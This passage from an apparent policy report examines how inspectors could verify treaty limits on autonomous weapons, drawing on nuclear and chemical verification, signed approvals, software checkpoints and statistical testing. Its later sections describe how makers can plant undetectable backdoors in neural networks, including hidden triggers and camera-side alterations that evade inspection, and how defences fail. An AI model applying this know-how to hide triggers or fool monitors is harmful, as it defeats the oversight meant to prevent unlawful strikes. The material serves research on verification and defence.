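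Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected state cannot refuse it. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to invoke such inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. They propose that measurements should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This could work for autonomous weapons if the parties agreed on a trigger that anyone could observe, such as a missing attack record, but few signs of a software violation are that clear.

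Andersson Sundén and colleagues also see a deeper difference: a chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present, whereas an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The specimen clause avoids some of that judgement by forbidding any change to the recognition software during flight.

### Sites that nobody declared

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and measurements the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that nobody is diverting nuclear material to bombs. Each state declares its facilities and keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and measure. They visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly somebody could turn the material into a weapon. Baker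 reports that the agency aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive materials.

That figure applies only to declared facilities. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons at secret sites while inspectors were visiting its declared ones. The discovery, in the early 1990s, led governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their ordinary safeguards agreements. It requires wider declarations and gives inspectors access to nearly any location in the country. Inspectors can swab surfaces there for laboratory tests that look for particles of nuclear material the state's declaration does not explain. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, although undetected violations would not appear in that record. Many states have still not adopted the protocol.

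Inspectors rarely find a secret site by themselves. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA's inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Even a false declaration can help inspectors find secret work, because it commits the state to details that may prove inconsistent. Baker gives the example of Syria, which the agency concluded had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

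The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and does not require members to report on their activities. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly went on developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Negotiations to add a verification protocol failed in 2001. Wasil and colleagues record that the United States rejected a proposed method because it could have exposed companies' proprietary information. Inspectors of military AI would face the same difficulty, since much of it comes from private firms. There would also be fewer potential defectors, because a small team could write the forbidden part of a drone's program in an ordinary office, while biological weapons require laboratories and people who handle the germs.

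### A green light or a red one

Inspectors sometimes have to confirm something about an object they are not allowed to see. If a state promises to dismantle a nuclear bomb, its treaty partners want to know that the container it presents holds a bomb. The state cannot open the container for them, because the bomb's design is secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping others to build one. An information barrier is a device that measures the object and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

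Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) tested one in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed "Torland" and Britons playing inspectors from "Luvania". The dummy bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium.

The inspectors first swept the rooms with radiation monitors for other, hidden radioactive material, then sealed the places where somebody could carry material out. They added glue mixed with glitter to each seal and photographed the random pattern, which is very hard to copy. The host's staff then pointed the barrier's detector at the closed container. Radioactive materials emit gamma rays of characteristic energies, and the device compared the energies it recorded with those of the declared material. It showed a green light if they matched and a red one if they did not, and deleted the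 data at once. The teams repeated the measurement as dismantlement proceeded. They also checked every other container for radioactivity, so that the bomb's core could not leave in a box that supposedly held something else.

The light turned green all four times, and the inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the same object throughout. But seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have made measurements unsupervised. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, the hosts put security first and withheld building plans and details of the containers. The inspectors left unsure what the building was for and whether the host could fool the detector.

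Even a perfect run does not solve what the two governments call the initialisation problem. The green light confirms that the declared radioactive material is present, but many objects other than bombs could contain it. In the exercise, the light turned green four times although there was no bomb. A matching software hash has the same weakness.

### Trusting the box

Both sides have to trust the measuring device, but what reassures one may worry the other. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, distinguishes two checks. Certification is the host's check that the device will not leak secrets, and authentication is the inspector's check that the device is genuine and that its lights reflect real measurements. The host usually keeps the device before an inspection and so has a chance to tamper with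 it. After the device has measured a warhead, the host has good reason not to let the inspector take the device apart.

British and Norwegian engineers tried to ease this by jointly designing the box from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module with a spare, then examine the parts thoroughly. A host who tampered with one module would therefore risk the inspector choosing it. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, reports that they have since tested the box on real plutonium, where it checks whether the ratio of two isotopes exceeds an agreed threshold. They also wrote its software in both a high-level language and assembly code, which is closer to the instructions a processor executes, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. In the 2009 exercise, however, the players only pretended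 to authenticate the equipment, and after eight years of collaboration the governments still called the box a research tool. Inspectors would have much more to verify in a drone's targeting software than in this box, which performs one calculation and has two lights.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) proposed avoiding the problem by never recording the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and cryptographers have since applied the idea to AI models. A 2012 paper illustrates it with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob checks nine pairs of his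 choice and finds that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If those buckets held *r* marbles each and the bags hold *x* and *y*, Bob now counts *r* + *x* and *r* + *y*. The totals are equal only if *x* = *y*, but Bob does not know *r* and so learns almost nothing about *x*.

To check a warhead, the host sends neutrons through it onto a grid of detectors. The counts alone would reveal the warhead's design, because more neutrons get through where it is thin and fewer where it is dense. To hide the design, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count before the inspection. If a genuine warhead would add *T* counts at a given point and the agreed total is *N*, the host loads *N* − *T*. The test warhead then adds *X* counts, and the detector ends at *N* − *T* + *X*. If the test warhead is identical to the genuine one,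 *X* equals *T* and the inspector sees a grid where every detector ends at *N*, apart from random variation of about √*N*, or about 71 for the 5,000 counts used in the designers' simulations. If the host has removed some plutonium, more neutrons get through at certain points, and the detectors there end above *N*.

A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host must prepare several detector grids and several warheads, and the inspector decides at the last moment which grid to use with which warhead. A host who prepares one grid for the real warhead and another for the fake has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵) over five rounds. In a lecture, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 per cent.

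Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the scheme in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They found an advantage in the flat result. Because the detectors hold no secret after a successful test, the inspector can take them away and confirm that they work. But they also found that a failed test is dangerous for an honest host. If the warhead sits slightly out of position, its edges show up in the grid, and if the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the whole secret starting pattern. The initialisation problem also remains, because the method proves only that the objects are alike. Without one warhead that everybody accepts as genuine, they could all be equivalent to an empty container.

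*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) describes a later design that protects the secret by physical means, without electronics or software. This is possible because a warhead is a physical object. Inspectors verifying compliance with a treaty on decision logic would have to examine software, and they would almost certainly need other software to do it.

### Bans that work without inspectors

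Some bans have held without inspections, such as the protocol that the CCW's members adopted in 1995 against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army is known to have fielded such weapons on a large scale since. Armed forces gave up little, because they had other ways to disable an enemy and kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomous targeting could give armed forces a much larger advantage, particularly where jamming cuts the link to the operator, so states would be more tempted to cheat.

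Civil society does much of the monitoring of landmines. States that joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines report to each other every year. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private organisations, has also published the *Landmine Monitor* since 1999, with findings on who uses, makes and stockpiles mines. Its researchers would find drones harder to monitor. A mine stays in the ground, where a deminer can identify it years later, and its presence is evidence that somebody used a banned weapon, whereas the wreck of a drone may come from a legal model.

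The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed a similar path. A group of states negotiated it outside the CCW after 2007, with a deadline and the option of voting, and 111 states signed. In their essay sorting the 128 agreements, Wan and colleagues recommend the same route for autonomous weapons and argue that, because of the convention, using cluster munitions now damages the user's reputation. They don't measure this damage, and they acknowledge that the United States, Russia and China stayed out and that both Russia and Ukraine have openly used the weapons. Public shame also depends on the public being able to see what happened.

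### What carries over to software

States could reuse the data exchanges of earlier regimes almost unchanged. They could declare their drone types, the bases that hold the drones and the software version on each drone, and announce updates as the parties to New START announced missile movements. Inspectors could choose one drone from a hundred at the last moment. Inspectors would not need full access from the start. Baker notes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

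Software is easier to inspect than warheads in some respects. Inspectors can use hashes to check whether two copies of a program are identical, whereas two measurements of the same warhead never agree exactly, so the parties have to settle how much difference to tolerate. If a whole fleet runs the same version, inspectors need to examine only one genuine copy, but they have to measure warheads one at a time. The initialisation problem is also less severe for software, because an inspector can run a program and watch what it does but can't set off a warhead to see whether it is real.

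Counting weapons helps much less in verifying limits on software. A state that wants more warheads than a treaty allows has to build them, store them and put them on missiles, and each step takes time and may be visible. A software update can change a drone's decision logic without changing the number of drones that inspectors count. Monitoring the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk worked because an SS-20 is too big to hide in a car, whereas a forbidden program would fit on a memory card or could be sent out by radio.

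The other difficulty is that software can change much faster than nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States would need days or weeks to put nuclear weapons back on its bombers, and many months to load extra warheads onto its submarines, because each boat has to return to port in turn. Since these changes are slow, the other side can learn a good deal from a few visits a year. A state given 12 hours' notice of a chemical weapons challenge inspection would struggle to clean every trace out of a plant, but it would have ample time to change a drone's software.

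Inspectors stayed at Votkinsk continuously, so there were no gaps between visits. For a drone, the equivalent would be a device inside it that records every change to its software, but inspectors would have to trust that device while it was in the possession of the drone's owner.

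## Inspecting which parts of a weapon can give the order to fire

Before inspectors can watch a drone's software for changes, they have to decide which parts of it matter. A drone may run separate programs for its battery, camera, radio, navigation and warhead, and most of these cannot set off the warhead. Mittelsteadt's inspection method therefore starts at the firing mechanism and works backwards, identifying which parts can send it a command, which parts can send commands to those, and so on. If every route leads back to a person, inspectors don't need to read the rest of the code.

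### Zones and checkpoints

The method divides a weapon into verification zones, where the owner lets inspectors examine the code, the hardware or both, and quarantine zones, which stay closed and are assumed to contain AI. This assumption does the owner no harm as long as the closed part cannot command the firing mechanism. The operating system, which shares out memory and processing time among the other programs, would normally be quarantined because armed forces guard it closely. Mittelsteadt draws a comparison with the iPhone, since Apple would much rather show an inspector the code of the flashlight than that of the whole phone.

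The simplest way to keep the zones apart is an air gap, meaning that no wire or radio link connects them. Where they need to exchange data, the owner can install a checkpoint, an interface that every instruction must pass through to enter a verification zone. The checkpoint lets through only certain instructions from certain sources. Because it does so little, its code could be short enough for an inspector to understand, and perhaps for engineers to verify formally. In a variant that Mittelsteadt calls a "centaur checkpoint", an AI in a closed zone can send target coordinates to the weapon but not the instruction to fire.

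Mittelsteadt's example is a military drone whose owner says it cannot use force without a human in the loop. The owner lets an inspector examine the subsystem that releases the weapons but keeps others closed, such as fuel management. The inspector checks whether the release subsystem contains AI, then traces each of its inputs to a source. If instructions can arrive from a closed subsystem, the inspector cannot clear the drone, although this doesn't prove that an AI controls it. If instructions can come only from open subsystems without AI, the drone passes.

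Checking only the connections that lead into the weapon release saves a great deal of work. In a drone with twelve subsystems, including the weapon release, each of which might send instructions to any other, there are 12 × 11 = 132 possible one-way connections. The inspector has to account for the 11 that lead into the weapon release and can ignore the other 121, however much code they involve.

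The proposal is weak where the barrier consists only of software. An operating system can usually alter the memory of the programs it runs. If the checkpoint is one of those programs and the operating system is closed to inspection, code the inspector hasn't seen can rewrite the rule the inspector has read. Running the checkpoint on its own small processor would largely avoid this, and the inspector could see that the processor was there.

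### Tracing an approval in the specimen clause

The specimen clause allows a loitering munition to strike only a target that a named operator has approved. Unlike Mittelsteadt's drone, which releases a weapon, a loitering munition is itself the weapon. If its warhead explodes on contact, the navigation program can carry out an attack by steering it into a truck. Letting inspectors examine the navigation software would expose far more than the owner is likely to accept, so the barrier is better placed in the arming circuit, which makes the warhead able to explode.

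The munition also needs a way to recognise a genuine approval. A digital signature can provide it. This is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with a matching public key can check. The operator's console would sign a message containing the operator's name, a picture and position of the target, the time, and the munition's serial number. Without the serial number, one approval could arm a whole fleet. The checkpoint would hold only the public key, so software on board could not forge an approval. It would arm the warhead only if

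signature valid, **and** serial number correct, **and** time now − time of approval ≤ 20 minutes.

| Part | Zone | What the inspector has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Arming circuit | Verification | It responds only to the checkpoint |
| Checkpoint, with its own processor and clock | Verification | It applies the three conditions above and disarms the warhead when the time runs out |
| Signing device at the operator's console | Verification | It signs only when someone presses a button, and nobody can copy the secret key |
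| Radio | Quarantine | It can reach the arming circuit only through the checkpoint |
| Camera, recognition software and navigation | Quarantine | They can reach the arming circuit only through the checkpoint |

Inspectors can leave the radio closed because it only carries the signed message. It might lose an approval or deliver it late, but it could not forge one. An operator could also load a signed approval by cable just before launch, and the munition would then need no radio.

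If the munition passes, the inspector knows that its warhead cannot arm unless the signing device has approved a strike within the previous 20 minutes. This result holds only until someone changes the checkpoint after the inspection. The warhead also stays armed if the closed software switches to a similar truck after the approval, and checking for that requires tests of the recognition software.

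### Chips, wires and receivers

An owner who refuses to show any code might still let an inspector look at the hardware. Mittelsteadt considers this less intrusive, since looking at a circuit board reveals little of its design. The inspector would check whether a subsystem contains an AI chip, whether anything connects that chip to the weapon release, and whether the weapon has a receiver for human commands.

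AI chips perform many simple multiplications at once, and these make up most of a neural network's computation. In 2021 Mittelsteadt expected such chips to become a clear sign that a weapon used AI. He cited a McKinsey estimate that chips made solely for AI would make up 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems within five years. Mittelsteadt acknowledged that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones, and recommended checking for AI chips only as a first step before closer inspection.

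The war in Ukraine has since shown that small drones are a large exception. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone that runs machine vision on an Orange Pi 5, a general-purpose single-board computer that costs $120 to $150. According to heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4*, Ukrainian intelligence found a Raspberry Pi 4, a similar board popular with hobbyists, in the "tracker" of a jet-powered Russian drone. Bild's *Lightweight AI for Autonomous Drones* describes a neural network that runs on a $21 computer and steers tiny drones, although it does not choose targets. An inspector who finds no specialised chip therefore cannot conclude that a drone has no AI.

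Finding an AI chip is not conclusive either, because the chip does not show whether a person or a program picks the target. The Jetson Orin, a palm-sized computer made by Nvidia, combines a graphics processor suited to AI with an ordinary processor and costs $249, according to TechSpot. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that Russia's V2U drone uses one to identify and select targets. But Litnarovych's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* reports that a Shahed-136 attack drone that came down in Ukraine in June 2025 had both a Jetson Orin and a radio modem that let operators steer it by hand from up to 150 kilometres away. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that the same module, found in a new Russian cruise missile, "may indicate" the use of AI.

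Much of the AI in these drones is optional. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* describes the TFL-1, a Ukrainian module that guides a drone through its last 400 to 500 metres even if the operator loses the link. According to TechRadar, it fits the Vyriy 15, a drone that costs about $500 and is otherwise flown by hand. An inspector could find no AI in a Vyriy 15, and a technician could fit the module later the same day. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026) reports that Russia has also added machine vision to the Gerbera, a $10,000 drone it built to draw fire away from the Shahed. As such equipment spreads, an initial inspection that flags every drone with a capable chip will flag most of the fleet.

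Cheap chips also weaken the case for limiting computing power as a way to control military AI. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets so that they will run on inexpensive chips, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that computing power may track risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally, and that limits on it could then become technically enforceable. This may hold for systems that plan whole campaigns, but it is much less plausible for a drone that recognises trucks.

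An inspector can learn more from the wiring than from the chip. Militarnyi reports that in one mode, the Orange Pi drone detonates its charge on a command from the machine-vision system. An inspector would be looking for this kind of direct route from computer to warhead, whatever the computer's price. If the only wire to the detonator came from a checkpoint, the owner could install any chip elsewhere in the drone without enabling it to fire. But the inspector also has to know where the wire's signals originate, and if they come from a processor running closed software, examining the board will not be enough.

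The absence of a receiver is more informative than its presence. Gubrud (2014) argues in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that if a weapon has neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator, one may reasonably infer that its makers intended it to operate autonomously. A weapon with a link may still be capable of operating autonomously, as the Shahed with the modem illustrates.

A Russian attack in July 2026 illustrates the first. A drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts found cameras and Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage of that drone and others like it, but no antennas for contact with an operator. It also reports that none of the half-dozen drones in the group was transmitting.

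A missing antenna doesn't prove that a weapon chooses its own targets, because a missile aimed at fixed coordinates chooses nothing and doesn't need an antenna either. The experts could also read the code on the drone's computer, which the Russians had not encrypted. It showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. The experts believe an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to pick out a target there, such as propane tanks. Under the specimen clause, the parties would then have to argue over whether the operator's choice of a petrol station counted as approval of a particular tank, which they could not settle by inspecting the hardware.

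### When the person only passes on the machine's choice

Even when the order to fire comes from a person, it may originate with another machine. A program could recommend a target and an operator could press the button without really looking, and the checkpoint would still receive a valid approval. *Compliance by Design II* (2026), an article on American combat software from the Lieber Institute, a research institute at the West Point military academy, warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. It describes a particular danger in fast or long operations where one person supervises several aircraft.

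The command itself may also be vague. In February 2026 an operator on the ground gave high-level commands to an experimental American combat aircraft during a four-hour flight, and software called Sidekick interpreted and carried them out. Nothing suggests that this test involved a strike, but an instruction such as "attack the vehicles in that valley" would come from a human and still leave the choice of targets to software. Drafters can address this by specifying what an approval message must contain. The checkpoint in the specimen munition could reject any message that did not contain one position and one picture. This would make the approval specific, although it would not ensure that the operator had thought about it.

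Networks make inspection harder because the program choosing the target may run far from the weapon. CSIS reports that Ukraine increasingly requires its drones and reconnaissance systems to connect to shared platforms that combine data from many sources. If a server on such a network held the secret key, it could approve targets by itself, and the munition would still pass inspection. The inspector therefore has to trace the connection from the munition to the device that signs the approvals. That device could be small and separate from the console's other software, with a button wired directly to it. But a state might have thousands of these devices, and the inspector would have to establish that no undeclared device held a working key. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq, where the sites that mattered were undeclared.

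### Building weapons that inspectors can check

Few existing weapons would fit this scheme. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that their subsystems are often too interconnected to separate easily into zones, and that sending every instruction through one checkpoint could slow a weapon down. The delay would hardly matter for an approval that lasts 20 minutes, but it might for a gun that has to shoot down an incoming missile. Mittelsteadt's main reply is that states should introduce zones gradually as they develop new weapons. The United States has also carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention gradually. In 2021, 24 years after the convention took effect, it was still making the required changes and aimed to complete its disarmament by 2023.

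New American aircraft already have some of the necessary separation. The Lieber Institute article describes a government-owned architecture that separates the autonomy software from the aircraft and connects the two through standard interfaces, so that the Air Force can buy from competing suppliers. In an April 2026 test, control of one aircraft passed among three companies' programs during a three-hour flight. A standard interface would be a natural place for a checkpoint, but it does not serve as one yet. Its purpose is to let different programs control the aircraft, and inspectors worry about how easily those programs can be swapped.

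Owners will also object that inspection exposes weaknesses. The zones protect what many of them value most. An enemy can copy a drone's hardware design within weeks, according to CSIS, but encrypting the AI software greatly slows its efforts to build an equivalent system. Under this scheme the recognition software stays closed. Signed approvals allow the radio to stay closed too. The Orange Pi drone had a customised antenna for a non-standard frequency, which helped it avoid common jammers, so an inspector who examined the antenna would learn something useful to an enemy. The owner does have to reveal the method of checking signatures, but a well-designed method remains secure when everyone knows how it works, provided the key stays secret. An enemy who learned of a programming error in the checkpoint might still use it to disable the weapon.

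Loitering munitions are good candidates for redesign in one respect, because they destroy themselves in use. An army at war replaces them much faster than it replaces aircraft, so a rule for new models would soon cover most of the munitions it fires. The rule would suit factory-built munitions with a sealed warhead and arming circuit, but it would do little about the small drones that Ukrainian forces turn into weapons by attaching an improvised explosive. A soldier who can attach a charge to a drone can also attach a fuse that has no checkpoint, and Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024.

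## Testing what the targeting software will do

A checkpoint can ensure that an operator approved a strike within the last 20 minutes, but the recognition software may still steer the munition into the wrong truck. An inspector has to examine that software to find out how often this would happen. If the owner provides a copy on a computer in a guarded room, the inspector can read the code, run the software on test pictures, or try to prove mathematically that it has certain properties. The inspector can also study the activity inside its neural network to learn how it reaches its answers, an approach researchers call interpretability.

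| Method | Works best on | What a clean result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Short programs that people wrote by hand | The parts the inspector read contain no forbidden instruction | Anything in a neural network's weights |
| Tests | Any software that runs | Violations are probably rarer than a certain rate, in scenes like those in the tests | Rare or unfamiliar scenes, hidden triggers |
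| Formal verification | Short programs, and small changes to a network's input | The stated property holds for every input in the stated range | Anything outside that property or range |
| Interpretability | Neural networks | The inspector found no suspicious mechanism | Mechanisms the inspector did not recognise |

### What an inspector can learn by reading

An inspector can find the list of target types, the confidence threshold and any instruction that changes them in the hand-written part of the software. A line that lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 once the drone crossed a certain border would be obvious to a programmer who read it. Security specialists call such a hidden instruction a logic bomb. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares checking military AI to searching for logic bombs and for malware that stays inactive when it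 detects a test.

The same trick is much harder to find in a neural network. If the network receives the drone's position along with the picture, its makers can train it to be less strict in one region, which spreads the change over millions of weights. An inspector can at least check which inputs the network receives. A network that receives only the picture is not given the date or the position, though it might recognise a landscape.

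Sometimes a government cannot show the code for software it bought because it has never seen that code. Many commercial programs for combat aircraft depend on proprietary algorithms, and the Lieber Institute article on American combat software notes that this limits how thoroughly even the buyer can review them.

### How many clean tests are enough

An inspector can test the software without understanding it, by showing it a series of scenes and counting how often it picks a forbidden target. For the specimen clause, one trial might be a simulated flight in which the approved truck passes under a bridge and a similar truck comes out. The trial counts as a violation if the munition follows the second truck and strikes it.

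Let *p* be the true rate of violations, and suppose that the trials are independent and resemble the scenes the munition will meet in use. The chance of seeing no violation in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the inspector rules out any value of *p* that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

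For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. After *n* clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 3/*n*. An inspector needs about 300 clean trials to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100, and 29,956 to support a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. If one violation occurs, the claim for the lower rate requires about 47,400 trials in total.

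Even one strike on a forbidden target per 10,000 munitions launched may be too many. At just under that rate, an army that launched two million munitions, about the number of drones Ukraine built in 2024, would make almost 200 such strikes.

The software can process 30,000 stored pictures quickly, but test flights are slow and expensive. If every flight destroyed a $500 drone, 30,000 flights would cost $15 million in drones, and at a hundred flights a day they would take ten months. Most trials would therefore have to use recordings or simulations. The inspector must also ensure that the trials are independent, because 30,000 frames from one video of one truck are nearly identical and may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

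The parties can arrange the tests to protect both sides. The owner gives the inspector a hash of the software before the inspector reveals the test pictures, so the owner cannot train the network on them. Seeing the network's answer for each picture would help an enemy work out how to disguise a tank, so a device like the information barrier for warheads could display only the number of violations. The inspector would have to trust that device, and would still need some assurance that the munitions run the same software that was tested.

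### Scenes that the tests left out

The arithmetic applies only to scenes like those in the tests, and neural networks can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes this brittleness as a rapid decline in performance outside the conditions of the training data, sometimes caused by differences a person would consider irrelevant. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. If engineers keep adjusting the software until it does well in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical scenes. This mechanism is familiar from civilian AI.

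A small gap in the tests can invalidate the result. Suppose the tests left out a kind of scene that makes up 1 per cent of those on a battlefield, and the software picks a forbidden target in one in ten of these scenes. Its overall violation rate is then at least 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit that 30,000 trials without a violation seemed to confirm.

An inspector could test each kind of scene separately, but the number of trials grows quickly. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three times of day make 60 combinations, and 30,000 trials for each come to 1.8 million. That is feasible with simulated pictures if the simulation is realistic. Some conditions are hard to reproduce. The Lieber Institute article singles out jamming, which can disrupt how a system combines data from its sensors and so change its decisions. Armed forces are also reluctant to show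 a foreign inspector how their weapons behave under jamming.

Certifying the software only for the conditions in the tests would be easier to defend, and the treaty could forbid its use elsewhere. An inspector who later found the wreck of a munition in a snow-covered town would then need to check only whether the certificate included snow and towns.

### Triggers that no test will find

The mistakes discussed so far were accidental, but an owner who wants to cheat can make the software behave well in every test and break the rule on command. Suppose it breaks the rule only when 40 chosen points in the picture form a particular pattern of light and dark. If each point is equally likely to be light or dark, a random picture has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of matching. The chance that any of 30,000 test pictures sets off the trigger is about 1 in 37 million.

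Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a maker can hide such a mechanism far more thoroughly. The maker of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can use a secret key to alter any input very slightly and get whatever answer they want. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants a small change to the requested amount that guarantees approval.

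The owner of a munition could program its camera software to alter pictures before they reach the targeting network. The software would leave the pictures unaltered during an inspection, so the network would label a bus "bus". In war, the software would add a pattern too faint for a person to notice, causing the network to label the same bus "tank".

The paper has two main results, which differ in what the inspector may see. One applies to any model but assumes that the inspector can only run it. The maker adds a component that checks whether faint details of the input form a valid digital signature and, if they do, outputs an answer the maker chose. Even an inspector who could run both the altered program and the original could not, with any feasible amount of computing, find an input on which they differ. Seeing examples of inputs that trigger the component would not help the inspector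 make a new one. The proof assumes only that nobody can forge the signatures, and the signed approvals in the specimen munition depend on the same assumption. The proof does not cover an inspector who reads the weights, where the signature check might be visible.

The other result holds even if the inspector receives the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The maker follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one that combines randomly chosen wave functions and one that is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random units. The first proof assumes that no computer can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, in a reasonable time. The second assumes the same about finding a group of mutually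 connected points planted in a random network. Cryptographers consider these assumptions plausible but have not proved them.

A drone's recognition network has many layers and is neither of these models, but later work has narrowed that gap. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to deep networks and to a stronger, statistical kind of concealment that even unlimited computing power would not overcome. It also describes a 2024 result that hides backdoors in a class of neural networks and in language models, even from inspectors with full access, but needs much stronger cryptographic assumptions. An inspector therefore cannot clear a network just because the best available search found nothing, though none of this proves that any army has built such a backdoor.

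An inspector also cannot treat every odd reaction as evidence of cheating, because small changes to a picture can fool most ordinary networks, even if nobody has tampered with them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that the 2022 paper did not examine whether somebody without the key could fool the model just as easily.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

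Some defences do not require the inspector to find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which may destroy a faint trigger. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. A maker who knows about the noise can choose a trigger that survives it, and adding enough noise to defeat a strong trigger may make the classifier useless. Further training is also unreliable, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

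Another option is to check the training itself. The inspector, or several parties together, would supply the random numbers used in training, and the maker would prove that it had followed the agreed procedure. This would block the construction that tampers only with those numbers. However, it suits cases where the parties have already fixed the training method and data, whereas weapons makers choose both and treat them as secrets. Producing the proof would also take considerably more computing than the training.

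A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser 2024), presents ways to remove backdoors that nobody can detect. The idea is easiest to see for a linear function *f*, for which *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*). To get the answer for an input *x* that may contain a trigger, the defender picks a random *r* and runs the model on *x* + *r* and *r* instead of *x*. Each of these inputs looks random on its own, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. The method needs no access to the model's weights, which would appeal to an owner who wants to keep them secret. But the proofs assume that the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, and there is little reason to expect one in a task like distinguishing tanks from buses.

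The most encouraging result covers a narrower kind of backdoor, planted by poisoning, which means slipping examples with false labels into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that if the trigger enters the training only through such labels, a defender can reconstruct it using the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. This works because a procedure that teaches the trigger to a network from examples is also a way to learn the trigger from examples, so the defender can run it too. In experiments on four language models, no setting produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker and remained hidden from the defender.

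This helps a treaty inspector much less than it helps a state that fears a supplier or an enemy has poisoned its data. The weapon's owner controls the weights and the random numbers as well as the labels, and Kaneko's proof does not cover backdoors planted by someone with that much control. The inspector would also need labelled examples of the trigger, and is unlikely to have any before someone uses the trigger.

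### What a proof can cover

Formal verification avoids the problem of rare inputs because a proof covers every input in its range. But it requires an exact statement of what the software must do, which is easy to write for one rule in the specimen clause but not for another.

The easy one is that the munition sends no release signal after 20 minutes. In the design with a checkpoint, the release signal is the one that keeps the warhead armed. For every time *t* and every message the checkpoint might receive, the engineers have to prove that

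signal on at time *t* → a valid approval exists **and** *t* − time of approval ≤ 1,200 seconds.

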